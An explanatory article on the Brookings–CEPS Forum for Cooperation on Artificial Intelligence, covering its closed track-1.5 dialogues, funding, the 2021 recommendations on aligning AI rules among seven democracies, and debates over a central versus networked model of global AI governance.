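# The Forum for Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence (Brookings and CEPS)

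## What the forum is and how its dialogues work

The Forum for Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence (FCAI) is a series of closed meetings at which government officials and outside experts discuss AI policy. It is run by two think tanks, the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) in Brussels. The officials come from the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, the European Union (EU), Japan, Australia and Singapore, and the experts come from companies, universities and civil society. The forum makes no rules, and nothing an official says there binds a government. It publishes reports and meeting summaries, and occasionally holds public conferences.

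### Origins and membership

Canada adopted the first national AI strategy in 2017. By 2021, at least 60 countries had some kind of AI policy, according to the forum's first main report, *Strengthening international cooperation on AI* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2021). Several international bodies were already working on AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy market economies, does policy research and agrees on principles that its members are expected to follow but that no court enforces. The G7 brings together the leaders of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US, and the EU also takes part. In 2018 it agreed to set up a Global Partnership on AI. Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write technical specifications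 in committees where industry does much of the drafting.

According to Kerry and colleagues, Brookings and CEPS saw a need in 2019 for a deeper look at how governments could cooperate on AI development and policymaking, with officials and experts in the same conversation. Brookings's page about the forum and CEPS's *FCAI publishes progress report* (2021) both date its founding to 2019. But Joshua Meltzer, one of the founders, said at the report's launch that they had set up the forum in early 2020, according to the transcript from Brookings (2021). The two institutes probably agreed to work together in 2019 and started organizing some months later. The first roundtable took place in June 2020. That month, Brookings scholars also responded to the European Commission's white paper on AI. Their submission, Brookings (2020), argued that transatlantic cooperation could help the EU reach its own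 AI goals.

The forum began as a transatlantic group, with Canada, the EU, the UK and the US. Australia, Japan and Singapore joined before the October 2021 report. Kerry and colleagues justify the choice of these seven by citing their lead in AI policy and investment, their trade and security ties, and their shared democratic values. Together the seven produced almost half of world GDP at the time.

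The early counts of meetings differ because they cover different periods. The report gives eight roundtables in the 12 months from June 2020. CEPS counts nine in the 16 months from the same start, and Meltzer counts nine in 18 months, according to Brookings, so the forum had held nine by October 2021. It held four dialogues a year from 2023 to 2025. Dialogue 29 took place on March 31, 2026, and the forum met at least twice more by the end of July.

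### Leaders and donors

Three people led the forum at first. Cameron Kerry of Brookings had been general counsel and acting secretary of the US Department of Commerce, and had led the Obama administration's work on consumer privacy there. Meltzer, also at Brookings, had been a trade negotiator for Australia's foreign ministry and a diplomat in Washington, and was later an expert witness in EU litigation over data flows. Andrea Renda heads CEPS's work on regulation and the digital economy and studies how to design and evaluate rules. The forum's choice of topics reflects their interests in privacy law, trade law and regulatory policy.

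Brookings now names Kerry, Renda and Elham Tabassi as co-leaders. Tabassi directs the AI and Emerging Technologies Initiative at Brookings, according to The Future Society's *2025 Athens Roundtable Report*. Meltzer was still speaking for the forum in December 2025, when it helped organize a public conference in Brussels (Forum Europe, *Reflect on the International AI Summit 2025*, 2025). *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists Meltzer among its authors as a former senior fellow at Brookings.

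The 2021 report lists Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Salesforce among the donors to Brookings, along with the consultancies Deloitte and McKinsey, the World Bank, the US National Science Foundation and the US State Department. Facebook, Google and Microsoft were also donor members of CEPS. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) names Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft as general, unrestricted donors to Brookings. Some of the companies whose products the forum's recommendations would affect therefore help fund its hosts, as does a department of one participating government. Both documents state that donations do not influence the findings. Their donor lists cover each institution as a whole and give no sums, so they don't show how much of the forum's own work depends on this money.

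### From briefing guide to published summary

*Toward International Cooperation on Foundational AI Models* (Meltzer, 2023) and Melbourne Law School's staff profile *Dr Joshua Meltzer* both call the forum a track-1.5 dialogue. The term comes from how diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Officials negotiate for their governments in track 1, and private experts talk among themselves in track 2. In a track-1.5 dialogue, serving officials join private experts to exchange views, not to negotiate.

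Before a session, the organizers send participants a briefing guide. The one for Dialogue 29, Brookings' *AI growth acceleration versus distributional fairness* (2026), is a fair example. It covered whether AI would raise growth and who would gain, and distinguished how many firms and workers adopt AI from how much their work changes, since broad growth needs both. The evidence it presented was mixed. In one field study, a generative AI tool raised the output of customer-support staff by 15% on average, but in a trial with experienced software developers, work took 19% longer with AI tools from early 2025. In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives, about 70% of firms said they used AI, while about 90% reported no effect on jobs or productivity over the previous three years. The guide also laid out four competing accounts of how AI spreads through an economy, and noted that all of them could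 hold in different sectors or at different times.

Discussion questions may come with the guide. The questions for the spring 2026 session required participants to say which parts of a proposed framework to add or merge, and to name three instruments that deserved a central place in it.

The group then meets in private under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants report what they heard but not who said it. Afterwards the organizers write a summary without names, and Brookings publishes it with the guide. The delay before publication varies. The summary of the July 23, 2026 session appeared on August 11, while one dated April 26 appeared on July 17. The published guide is not always exactly the version participants had. The July guide, for example, uses the past tense for EU transparency rules that took effect on August 2, after the session.

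FCAI's meetings can't decide anything, but they can still be useful to officials. Brookings' *From Geneva AI security and US China dialogue* (2026) explains the value of such meetings in discussing a different series, Brookings' track-2 talks with Tsinghua University in Beijing. Talks of this kind give people room to test ideas and can take up a new issue before governments have fully worked out their positions. The argument applies fairly well to FCAI, perhaps with more force, because officials who may later draft or negotiate the rules hear the objections themselves. An official can also admit that a policy is going badly without causing a diplomatic incident.

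The format of the dialogues leaves a thin record. In the spring 2026 summary, for instance, a government official describes a mostly hands-off approach, with regulation only for specific harms and a policy refresh about every six months. The summary does not identify the government, and an outsider cannot tell whether the official's superiors would describe the approach the same way. The organizers choose what goes into the summaries, and phrases like "participants broadly agreed" appear without the number who agreed. Governments make no commitments that anyone could hold them to, which also makes it hard to show later that a meeting changed a policy.

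### What the dialogues have covered

Brookings publishes a list of the dialogues held since October 2022, with a short paragraph on each. Their subjects fall roughly into three periods, with some overlap in 2023.

| Period | Dialogues | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to June 2023 | 15, 16, 17, 19 | The EU AI Act and Canada's AI bill; general-purpose AI; the UN's Global Digital Compact; technical standards |
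| May 2023 to November 2024 | 18, 20 to 24 | Generative AI; the G7's Hiroshima AI Process; African AI strategies; AI safety institutes |
| February 2025 to March 2026 | 25 to 29 | Latin American AI strategies; company reporting under the Hiroshima process; AI sovereignty; energy and water; uneven economic diffusion |

In the first period, the agenda followed pending legislation. Dialogue 15, for example, covered the EU draft law's requirements for conformity assessment, the process of checking that a product meets a rule or standard. The release of powerful chatbots then led the forum to discuss generative AI and the safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments set up to test advanced models. Since mid-2025, the forum has spent more time on economics and power: which countries control the AI they depend on, who supplies the electricity, and which firms benefit.

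Inclusion was a recurring topic, though the forum itself stayed at seven governments. At Dialogue 17, in March 2023, participants commenting on the UN compact repeatedly raised the place of poorer countries. Dialogue 21 covered how the seven governments could bring the Global South into their policymaking.

The list dates Dialogue 24 to November 15, 2025, but places it between October 2024 and February 2025 and describes it as preparation for the first meeting of the safety institutes' network in San Francisco. That meeting took place in November 2024, so the year is almost certainly wrong. In June 2026 the list still ended with Dialogue 29 and omitted the spring session on mapping AI governance. The published guide dates that session to April 26, a Sunday, so the exact day may be wrong too, but the July guide refers to the session as the forum's last dialogue.

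### The spring 2026 session on mapping AI governance

Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026) published both the briefing guide for that session and an unusually full summary of it in *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape*. Participants discussed a draft of *Decoding AI Governance*, a report that Partnership on AI published jointly with Microsoft. In *Public Policy*, Partnership on AI calls itself a non-profit and "not a trade group or advocacy organization". The forum had ties to the report and its publishers. The publishers had planned a workshop with collaborators of Microsoft and Brookings before India's AI summit in February 2026, Microsoft gives money to Brookings, and the briefing guide presents the mapping as a follow-up to the forum's 2025 recommendations.

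The report starts from the premise that it is hard to see how the many laws, principles, codes and standards on AI fit together, and it proposes three tools to address this.

The first, the stack, orders these instruments from most to least abstract, with international declarations of shared values at the top, legislation in the middle, and industry standards with operational detail at the bottom. It grew from eight layers in 2020 to 15 in 2025.

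The map is a grid, with layers of the stack up the side and topics such as transparency, safety and accountability along the bottom. The topics come from the OECD's AI principles and the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Each instrument has a place on the grid, so a gap appears where a topic has many laws but hardly any technical standards, and a crowded square suggests duplicated work.

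The third tool, anchors and hooks, shows how governance instruments connect. An anchor is an instrument that gives others their context, and a hook builds from an anchor toward another layer or topic. The same instrument can be both. The report's example is the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of 39 questions about risk practices that AI developers answer publicly and voluntarily. Bogen and colleagues explain that the OECD runs the framework for the G7. It is an anchor for other instruments on identifying and managing risk, and a hook where it connects to the transparency duties in the EU AI Act. The report concludes from this that good connections can make governance coherent without every country adopting the same rules.

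Participants mostly liked the idea but worried about keeping the stack and map current, since the landscape can change within a week. They asked for a view by sector, especially for health care and finance. They also warned of "anchor inflation", in which so many instruments count as foundational that the label is no longer useful for organizing them. The OECD's principles and definition of AI came closest to an anchor for everyone. One suggestion was to publish equivalence tables between, for example, a national framework, NIST's framework and the ISO/IEC standard for AI management systems, so that a firm complying with one could see that it had largely satisfied the others.

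According to the summary, participants widely agreed that the number of instruments is not itself a problem. Problems arise when their definitions and scope diverge, and some participants argued that the burden of reconciling them falls hardest on small organizations and public bodies. Harmonization carries its own risk of settling on the weakest common rule. One speaker added that some apparent divergence only reflects governments moving in the same direction at different speeds.

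Singapore gave the most concrete example of governing AI without new law. It provides open-source testing tools, AI Verify and Project Moonshot. It also runs a sandbox, a supervised trial that pairs companies deploying AI with outside testers who look for a particular fault, such as invented facts or discrimination in hiring. The companies get their systems tested, the testers get work, and both help develop methods that others can use. Demand was strong enough that Singapore added an accreditation program for testers. Participants pointed to discussion papers as an alternative to premature rules on unsettled questions, such as who is liable when an AI agent causes harm during a task.

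One participant objected to the loose use of "interoperability", a common term in this field. Strictly, it applies to data formats and shared meanings, where systems exchange information and must interpret it the same way. Laws and organizations need only be compatible, meaning that different rules can coexist without forcing anyone to break one of them. Suppose two countries use the same electronic form for reporting AI accidents, but one requires companies to report and the other makes reporting voluntary. Their systems are interoperable, and their laws are compatible as long as a firm can obey both. The distinction matters because a government that calls its preferred law a condition of interoperability makes a political choice look like an engineering requirement. The confusion can also make a real technical limit look like settled policy.

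Participants disagreed more sharply over whether technical standards should directly include human rights requirements. One participant opposed this, arguing that standards are strong because they are not political instruments, and that politicizing them would weaken the agreement across countries that they depend on. The reply was that people who write standards must stay attentive to human rights frameworks, constitutional commitments and international law.

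Another speaker described a sequence in which public debate leads to principles, principles to regulation, and regulation to standards that show how to carry it out, followed by testing and certification. For decades, the EU has used standards to help carry out its laws. The case for neutrality is easy to accept for a file format but looks weaker for a standard that spells out how to comply with a law meant to protect people's rights, because whoever drafts it decides part of what the protection amounts to. Some participants noted that ISO's process is hard for civil society and small organizations to enter, and that outsiders struggle to influence the European standards for the AI Act, which may become the benchmark worldwide.

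## The case for aligning AI rules among democracies

Long before that session, Kerry and colleagues argued in the forum's October 2021 progress report that the seven governments should bring their AI rules closer together, and made 15 recommendations for doing so.

Meltzer and Kerry had made a version of the argument in February 2021 in Brookings' *Strengthening international cooperation on artificial intelligence*, which they addressed to the new Biden administration. They saw two threats to America's lead in AI: China, and foreign governments whose prescriptive rules might stifle innovation and discriminate against US technology companies. By October, scholars from CEPS had joined as co-authors, and the case rested on what all seven governments stood to gain. The February paper is still relevant because "alignment" doesn't specify which governments would change their rules to match the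 others', and the EU was then the closest to writing prescriptive rules.

### Why cooperate

AI research benefits from scale because groups can do more when they share data, computing power and skilled people. By 2019, teams from more than one country were already writing 27.8% of AI papers, and in 2018 Chinese researchers wrote about 3,000 papers with colleagues in the US, the EU, Australia, Canada or Japan. Kerry and colleagues point to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, whose grid links 170 computing centers in 42 countries to handle the data from its collider. Without cooperation, they argue, governments would pay for the same things twice. This is a good reason to share data and computers and to let researchers travel, but it has much less bearing on whether two countries should regulate a hiring program the same way.

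The case for similar regulation depends more on the cost of complying with different rules. A developer may have to build a different version of a model, and collect or store its data differently, for each market. The report cites a 2018 OECD estimate that regulatory divergence costs financial firms about $780 billion a year worldwide, or 5% to 10% of their turnover. National financial rules have accumulated over decades, so the figure can't be applied directly to AI, but it shows that such costs can be large.

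Kerry and colleagues argue that differing rules hurt small firms most because they have fewer lawyers and engineers to adapt to each market. The OECD found this in finance. The other example Kerry and colleagues give, the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is weaker support. It appears to have hurt small advertising companies more than Google and Facebook, but it is one law for the whole EU, so the harm is evidence that compliance can be expensive even under a common rule.

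Governments that want their own AI industry may restrict trade by requiring companies to store data inside the country or by discriminating against foreign investors. Kerry and colleagues expect such measures to shrink the market and weaken the incentive to invest. They also expect aligned rules to prevent a race to the bottom, in which countries attract companies by regulating them less.

The political reasons for aligning rules are the principles democracies share and China's use of AI to monitor and score its population. One analysis of 22 sets of AI ethics principles found accountability, privacy, fairness, transparency and cybersecurity in over 70% of them. Kerry and colleagues want democracies to turn such principles into a working alternative to China's approach. China also exports surveillance technology. Brookings cites Freedom House, a US group that monitors civil liberties, which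 counted 18 countries that had bought Chinese AI surveillance tools by 2018.

Yet China has published its own ethical principles, and Kerry and colleagues concede that these match Western ones in material ways. If written principles can overlap this much while practice differs widely, agreement on principles among the seven is weak evidence that their laws will match. Kerry and colleagues also accept that the hard part is putting principles into effect.

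### Alignment without a single law

Kerry and colleagues want agreement on basic principles, joint work where possible, and competition over the best solutions. They reject "complete global harmonization" because countries legitimately differ in their priorities, legal traditions, economies, populations and geography. Some variety is even useful, since governments can learn from each other's experiments.

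The OECD lists ways for governments to cooperate on regulation. The lightest is exchanging information, as they do at the forum. Stronger forms include adopting the same international standards, recognizing each other's tests and writing regulatory provisions into trade agreements. In the strongest form, a supranational institution makes the rules for everyone. The report's recommendations are mostly in the lighter half of this range.

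Kerry and colleagues thought AI was a good candidate for closer regulatory cooperation than usual, because in 2021 few countries had AI laws that would need changing. They underestimated how much AI regulation depends on older law. The EU's draft AI Act attached many of its duties to existing product-safety legislation. Privacy law was a bigger obstacle, as the report's chapter on data shows. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down Privacy Shield, which companies used to send personal data to the US, because American intelligence agencies might access the data and Europeans had no guaranteed redress in US courts. A shared AI policy would not have settled that conflict. The opportunity has also shrunk now that parts of the AI Act apply, since Kerry and colleagues had warned that finished laws would be much harder to reconcile than drafts.

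### The recommendations on regulation and data

Ten of the 15 recommendations, R1 to R10, concern regulation and data. Under these, governments should consider international cooperation whenever they draft AI policy (R1), keep refining a common approach to responsible AI (R2), and start with sectors such as health, transport and finance, where regulators already have experience (R6). They should also share their experience of using AI, agree on common requirements for buying it (R8), and study how data rules affect research (R10). European science academies had warned in April 2021 that public-sector researchers had no workable way to share health data outside the EU.

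R3 is a proposal for a common definition of AI, which matters because a law on AI applies only to what it defines as AI. Definitions in use in 2021 differed. Canada's directive on automated decisions covered technology that does tasks ordinarily requiring "biological brainpower", while Japan's guidelines for AI contracts defined AI technology as machine learning and related software. A program that solves problems with hand-written rules could therefore count as AI under Canada's directive but not under Japan's guidelines. Kerry and colleagues prefer a broad definition that names no particular technique. A narrow one lets regulators concentrate on the methods that worry them most, but it goes out of date, and developers can escape it by mixing methods. Their model is a definition by OECD experts, which describes AI as a machine-based system that, for objectives set by humans, makes predictions,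 recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments.

Under R4, governments would agree on a risk-based approach, with stricter duties for uses of AI that could do more harm. Both the US and the EU had endorsed this approach but interpreted it differently. The EU's draft sorted uses into four classes, from minimal to unacceptable, according to the danger to safety and fundamental rights. Under US guidance, agencies were to compare expected harm with expected benefit and accept some risks. The two methods can lead to different decisions about the same system. A diagnostic tool that makes occasional mistakes might still be worth having if the alternative is no diagnosis, and Kerry and colleagues note that countries may differ over whether to count the risks of *not* using AI.

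Regulators can share an idea and still apply it differently. The US has three classes of medical device, while Japan and the EU have four each, with different requirements for approval. Kerry and colleagues suggest a register that lists how each country classifies each application. This is one of the more practical ideas in the report, because developers could see the differences before they build anything, even if the rules never converge.

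R5 proposes redlines, uses of AI that all seven governments would prohibit. The list would start short, perhaps with social scoring by governments, and expand as they agreed on more. Even a short list is difficult to draft. The EU, for instance, wanted to ban systems that manipulate people's behavior, but many consumer apps do that to some degree and don't deserve a ban.

If seven governments must all agree on a list of redlines, it may prohibit only what nobody was doing anyway. A weak list does little harm if governments treat it as a minimum and each remains free to prohibit more. But if companies and trade partners start to treat anything off the list as acceptable, the strictest governments will find it harder to keep their additional prohibitions. The report describes redlines as a starting point, which suggests a minimum, but it includes no safeguard to stop them from becoming a maximum.

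R7 would create a joint platform for regulatory sandboxes, starting with a shared record of trials and their results. Later, governments could align the design of their sandboxes, so that a company might run a trial in one country and use the result in the others. Kerry and colleagues think the first stage could be done quickly and independently of the other recommendations. The second would be harder, because a successful trial with some rules suspended does not show that a product can comply with those rules. A sandbox at the US consumer finance regulator could suspend certain requirements for up to two years, while the EU's draft allowed trials only under strict supervision and before deployment.

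Accountability (R9) is mostly about audits. The EU's draft required outside assessors for AI in products already under safety law and for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or bodies. Developers of other high-risk systems could assess their own. Kerry and colleagues hope for a common audit framework, or at least compatible ones, which would let an international market for auditors develop. They also want checks to continue after a system goes on sale, since a system that keeps learning can develop faults later. Regulators would then need to see how the system works as well as its outputs. R9 itself is vague, however, and recommends only more cooperation "whether through market oversight and enforcement, auditing requirements, or otherwise".

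### Standards, China and trade

R11 calls for developing standards in steps. Committees would first agree on terms and definitions, and set standards for how systems should work only once there is enough experience to know what works. A public database would show which standards are in preparation and where. The reason for waiting is technical, but in the meantime products with a large market share can become the standard by default. Kerry and colleagues give the example of open-source tools from Google and Facebook that outside developers use to build their own AI.

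All seven governments support industry-led standards bodies. The report's annex on voting rules shows who can take part. ISO gives each full member country one vote, but its correspondent members may only observe. At the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that also writes standards, anyone can join a working group, but people must pay a membership fee or a fee for each ballot to vote on a standard. Staff time is probably a bigger barrier than the fees. A large company can pay an engineer to attend committee meetings for years, but a university or consumer group usually can't.

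The report's recommendation R14 calls for public money to help academics and small companies take part in setting standards, and to hold more meetings in poorer countries. That would help, but it would not remove the advantage of the largest companies, since the report treats commercial success in AI as the key to leadership on standards. That advantage matters more where standards carry legal weight, as in the EU's draft law, which presumed that a company following the relevant standards complied with the law.

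Recommendation R12 deals with China, whose government directs its standards work much more closely than the seven do. Kerry and colleagues want Chinese experts to keep taking part, but they also want the seven to agree on penalties, including trade measures, for anyone who uses the standards bodies to slow or stall the work. They acknowledge that their evidence of a problem is thin. Anecdotal reports suggested that some Chinese participants had contributed usefully and that proposals serving mainly Chinese interests had failed at ISO, the IEC and the IEEE, partly because of the voting rules. Brookings' *Why international cooperation matters in the development of artificial intelligence strategies* defends R12 as protecting technical knowledge from political posturing. But applying R12 requires someone to judge whether an objection in committee is obstruction or honest disagreement. If governments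 make that judgment and back it with trade penalties, they politicize the standards work themselves, which the report warns against elsewhere.

The forum returned to the subject in *Can democracies cooperate with China on AI research*, a Brookings working paper on whether research ties can last. The paper discusses concerns that joint work might help China overtake democracies and that Western companies might be contributing to repressive tools.

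R13 would extend to services a trade rule that now covers only goods. Under a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement, members must base their technical regulations on international standards, unless a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate. But companies sell much of their AI as a service, so the same image-recognition software could be covered when built into a camera but not when sold as an online subscription. Kerry and colleagues propose writing equivalent rules for services into trade deals between small groups of countries, and later into the WTO's own rules.

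The worry about weak common rules becomes more serious once a trade agreement treats the international standard as the default, because a government that wants something stricter may have to justify it. A minimum that seemed harmless in a joint declaration could then work as a maximum. The exception for ineffective standards leaves room for stricter rules, but how much depends on who interprets it.

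### An example: one product, three countries

The report describes a hypothetical product that combines a language model from Canada, a video algorithm from Japan and network analysis from France, but doesn't say what the product is for. Suppose a company wants to sell it to railways in Canada, Japan, the EU and the US. The language model reads staff reports, the video algorithm watches platforms for crowding, and the network analysis uses hand-written rules to work out how delays spread from station to station.

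If the four markets wrote their 2021 approaches into law, the French component might count as AI in Canada but not in Japan. The video algorithm would be a bigger problem. Counting passengers is fairly harmless, but if the same software could recognize faces, the EU's draft would require an outside assessment and prohibit some uses. An American agency would weigh costs against benefits. Japan at the time considered binding requirements across all sectors unnecessary.

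| Source of the cost | What the company has to do | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Find out in each market which components legally count as AI | R3, a common definition |
| Risk classes | Classify the product again for each market, and add documents or human oversight where the rules demand them | R4, shared classes; R5 for functions that no market would allow |
| Audits and trials | Repeat similar tests for different regulators | R9, compatible audits using the standards in R11; R7 for trials |
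| Sale as an online service | Meet local technical rules that may ignore international standards | R13, trade rules for services |
| Video of passengers | Keep footage from one market out of training in another | R10, work on data rules and on ways to analyze data without moving it |

Audits could offer the largest saving. If each of the four markets required its own audit of each component, the company would need 12. If all four accepted one another's results, it would need only three, plus any required for the assembled product. That would take mutual recognition, which R9 does not include. A compatible framework would make the 12 audits more alike and therefore cheaper, but would not reduce their number.

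Some costs would remain in any case. The risk depends on how the railway uses the product, so auditing the components cannot determine it. Countries with a shared definition would apply their rules to the same systems but could still impose different duties.

### Joint research

In the last recommendation, R15, Kerry and colleagues propose that governments build something together and work out their differences along the way, because discussions of AI policy tend to stall when they stay abstract. The models for this are CERN, the Human Genome Project and the International Space Station.

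They set six criteria. A project should address a problem of global importance and be large enough that pooling resources makes a difference. Its results should be a public good, open to poorer countries as well. It should raise concrete regulatory and ethical questions, so that it also serves as a large shared sandbox. Governments should be able to measure its impact. They would start the project, but companies, researchers and civil society should help run it.

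On February 10, 2022, the forum held a roundtable on possible subjects. According to Brookings' *AI cooperation on the ground*, the candidates were climate change, public health, better measurement of the economy, and privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs), which let people analyze or share data without exposing personal information. The paper recommends two of them: using AI to monitor and manage climate change, and developing and adopting PETs faster.

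Both choices fit the criteria in different ways. Climate change crosses borders, and companies have little reason to pay for monitoring that benefits everyone. A European network of AI laboratories had also already proposed a center modeled on CERN for AI in earth observation, and the European Commission had put €50 million into the idea. But climate monitoring seems fairly weak as a shared sandbox, because satellite images of forests raise few of the questions that divide regulators, such as when the police may use face recognition.

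PETs address one of those divisions, the rules on moving personal data. In federated learning, for example, each hospital trains a model on its own patients' records and sends only the changes in the model to a central server, which combines them and returns an improved model to all the hospitals. The German Marshall Fund's *Where Transatlantic AI Cooperation Can Still Work* describes how the French-American company Owkin uses this method for biomedical research. Another technique, differential privacy, adds random noise to data so that researchers can see overall patterns but not individuals, and the US used it in its 2020 census. In 2021 many of these methods were still cumbersome and needed a lot of computing power, which slowed adoption and is a reasonable case for public funding. Public health might have made an equally good project, but the data rules that PETs are meant to ease would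 have hindered it.

Kerry and colleagues acknowledged the political obstacles. The projects they held up as models flourished in the 1990s, when governments were more optimistic about working together, and in 2021 Russia announced that it would leave the International Space Station.

### Open markets or sovereign AI

Keeping data at home while sharing what a model learns from it also appeals to governments that want sovereign AI, or AI that they control themselves. In 2021 Kerry and colleagues mostly treated digital sovereignty as a source of trade barriers, though they accepted that governments may legitimately want to identify and reduce their dependence on other countries. Since 2025 the forum has discussed sovereignty as a subject in its own right. Brookings' *The Forum for Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* also features "The American AI stack and the world", a daylong event in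 Washington on October 21, 2025. The stack here is the technology that AI needs, from chips and data centers to models and applications, not the stack of governance documents at the spring 2026 session.

Six of the seven governments worry that an American stack would make them dependent on an ally. The 2021 case does not really resolve this concern. Aligned rules would make the railway product cheaper, but they would not guarantee that the Canadian, Japanese and French suppliers could keep delivering. None of the 15 recommendations commits a government to keeping supplies open in a dispute. The report supports export controls that keep sensitive AI away from nondemocratic governments and warns against overreach, but an ally could reasonably wonder whether similar controls might one day apply to it.

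American policy gives other governments another reason to be cautious. A 2019 executive order launched the American AI Initiative, and Brookings lists opening markets for the country's AI industries among its aims. A government with few AI companies of its own may suspect that aligning rules mainly helps American companies sell in its market.

Common standards can reduce dependence as well as increase it. A railway that buys to a shared standard can switch to another supplier that meets it, while a railway with a custom national system may have no other supplier. This is probably the best argument for alignment to make to a government that cares about sovereignty. It works well for software and audits, which can have many suppliers, but poorly for advanced chips, which have few.

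The two aims conflict most directly in public purchasing. Under R8, governments would adopt common requirements so that companies can sell to many of them, whereas a sovereign AI policy may reserve contracts for domestic companies even if they charge more. How much extra to pay for that control is a political choice, and a 2018 cost estimate from banking is of little help.

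## One central body or a network of institutions

Governments that want compatible rules also have to decide where to work them out and who checks that developers comply. One proposal is a central agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which oversees nuclear safety and inspects nuclear sites. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for such a body in 2023, as Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues recount in *Network architecture for global AI policy* (2025). The forum's leaders prefer networked governance, in which many linked institutions share the work and none is in charge.

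### The case for a central body

An advanced AI model can harm people far from the country where its developer works, and a single agency with inspectors could hold every developer to the same rules. The UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which Guterres set up in 2023, concluded in its interim report that "a global governance framework is needed". But it did not recommend a particular institutional model, as Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues note in *Should the UN govern global AI?* (2024). It listed seven layers of functions, from scientific consensus at the bottom to compliance and accountability at the top, which either one institution or a network could perform.

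A draft of the final report, leaked in July 2024, also stopped short of proposing an international regulator. According to Kerry (2024), in *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN’s blueprint*, the advisers proposed a policy forum of member states, an exchange to evaluate technical standards, a global fund and an AI office in the UN Secretariat. Supporters of a central approach are therefore divided between those who want an agency with power over developers and those who want a UN hub to coordinate what everyone else does.

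In their best-known evidence, the advisers looked at seven major AI governance instruments from outside the UN and found that only the G7 countries had joined all of them, while 118 countries had joined none. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, overstate this slightly when they write that 118 countries remain excluded from existing international initiatives, since every UN member took part in adopting UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics. Their figures on computing are harder to dispute. American and Chinese companies run more than 90% of the data centers that other organizations use for AI work, and over 150 countries have no such data centers.

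Camelli and de Mooij concede that the OECD and the G7 can move faster on technical standards. But they argue that only the UN can bring every government together with companies and the public, and that rules made in small clubs would reflect the power of their few members. They say work on climate change, migration and pandemics advanced only once governments gathered scattered initiatives into one agreement with annexes. They want the same for AI, with six annexes on matters such as common tests for advanced models and access to computing power.

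Many developing countries also have a defensive reason to prefer the UN. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 of them in UN talks on AI, compares AI with international tax and debt, where poorer countries are now trying to correct systems that others designed. In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* (2026), Oweke argues that by joining early, these countries can avoid depending later on technology and rules they had no part in making.

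### The forum leaders' case for a network

Kerry, Meltzer, Renda and their co-author Andrew Wyckoff first argued in February 2024 that existing bodies should work in parallel and adjust as they learned. They wrote that the UN should not displace these bodies, and that a single governing body should not be the goal "within the foreseeable future". They pointed out that building the IAEA took decades and several treaties, and that too little was known about AI to settle on one institution.

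Kerry and colleagues developed the argument a year later. AI has far more uses than nuclear energy, so its risks range from biased decisions to biological weapons and require different experts. Capabilities also change after a model's release. They argue that bureaucracy and conflict between the great powers would slow a large central organization's response. Small groups of like-minded countries can act first, since they have jurisdiction over the leading companies and fewer interests to reconcile, and other governments can join later.

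Under this plan, the UN would concentrate on helping poorer countries get computing power, data and skills. UN members have shown some sympathy for limiting its role this way. In 2024 the General Assembly declined to let the Secretariat manage a fund for AI capacity-building. In the Global Digital Compact, the UN's agreement on digital policy that year, members sidestepped a proposal for a new body to coordinate standards.

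The argument for small groups also supports the forum itself, which has a narrow membership. It is in effect the G7 plus Australia and Singapore, with no African or Latin American government. Kerry and colleagues do call for wider participation in the G7's work and in standards bodies. But they had spent years discussing AI policy in a forum that did not include the governments that would join last under their plan, so agreement there is weak evidence that those governments would accept it.

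### From the G7 to the Hiroshima code of conduct

Kerry and colleagues rely mainly on one example. In 2016 Japan proposed that the G7's digital ministers study AI. The project went to the OECD, which adopted its AI principles in 2019. Countries outside the OECD signed up too, bringing the total to 44, and the G20 based a policy declaration on the principles.

The Global Partnership on AI also came out of the G7. Its founders first imagined an expert panel like the one that assesses climate science for the UN. The partnership started in 2020 with 15 members, grew to 29, and in 2024 merged its work with the OECD's in a group of 44 governments.

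After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Japan used its G7 presidency the following year to start the Hiroshima AI Process. The US and the EU agreed to develop a code of conduct for advanced models, and the White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading developers. The G7 drew on both for the code it adopted in late 2023. Another 49 governments then joined a group of supporters, and the OECD set up a system for companies to report on their compliance.

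Kerry and colleagues describe this as a six-month response to ChatGPT, though by their own dates it took most of a year. That was still faster than the UN. Guterres appointed his advisers in 2023. In August 2025, the General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue they had recommended, and the Dialogue first met in July 2026.

The example is good evidence that networks can spread ideas, but it offers little evidence about enforcement, because everything that passed along the route was voluntary. The code's political backing may also be fading. Leaders adopted nine declarations at the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, and according to Tanner and colleagues, none mentioned the Hiroshima process, even though an update to its reporting framework had come out in May. A supporter of networks could reply that the OECD kept the work going without the leaders.

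### How far the internet analogy goes

The forum leaders compare AI governance to the internet, whose hubs exchange data over many cables. If one cable fails, the data takes another path. Likewise, if the G7 stalls, the OECD or a group of safety institutes can carry on. Kerry and colleagues also cite Metcalfe's law, under which a network's effect grows with the square of the number of points it connects, so each new body should speed up the spread of information.

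The work of maintaining a network also grows roughly with the square of its size. Among *n* bodies there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, or 45 for ten bodies and 190 for 20. An extra link on the internet takes little work, but a working link between two institutions needs officials who read each other's drafts and go to each other's meetings. If all 20 bodies dealt with one central hub, they would need only 20 links, but they would lose all of them if the hub failed, which is the forum leaders' point about resilience.

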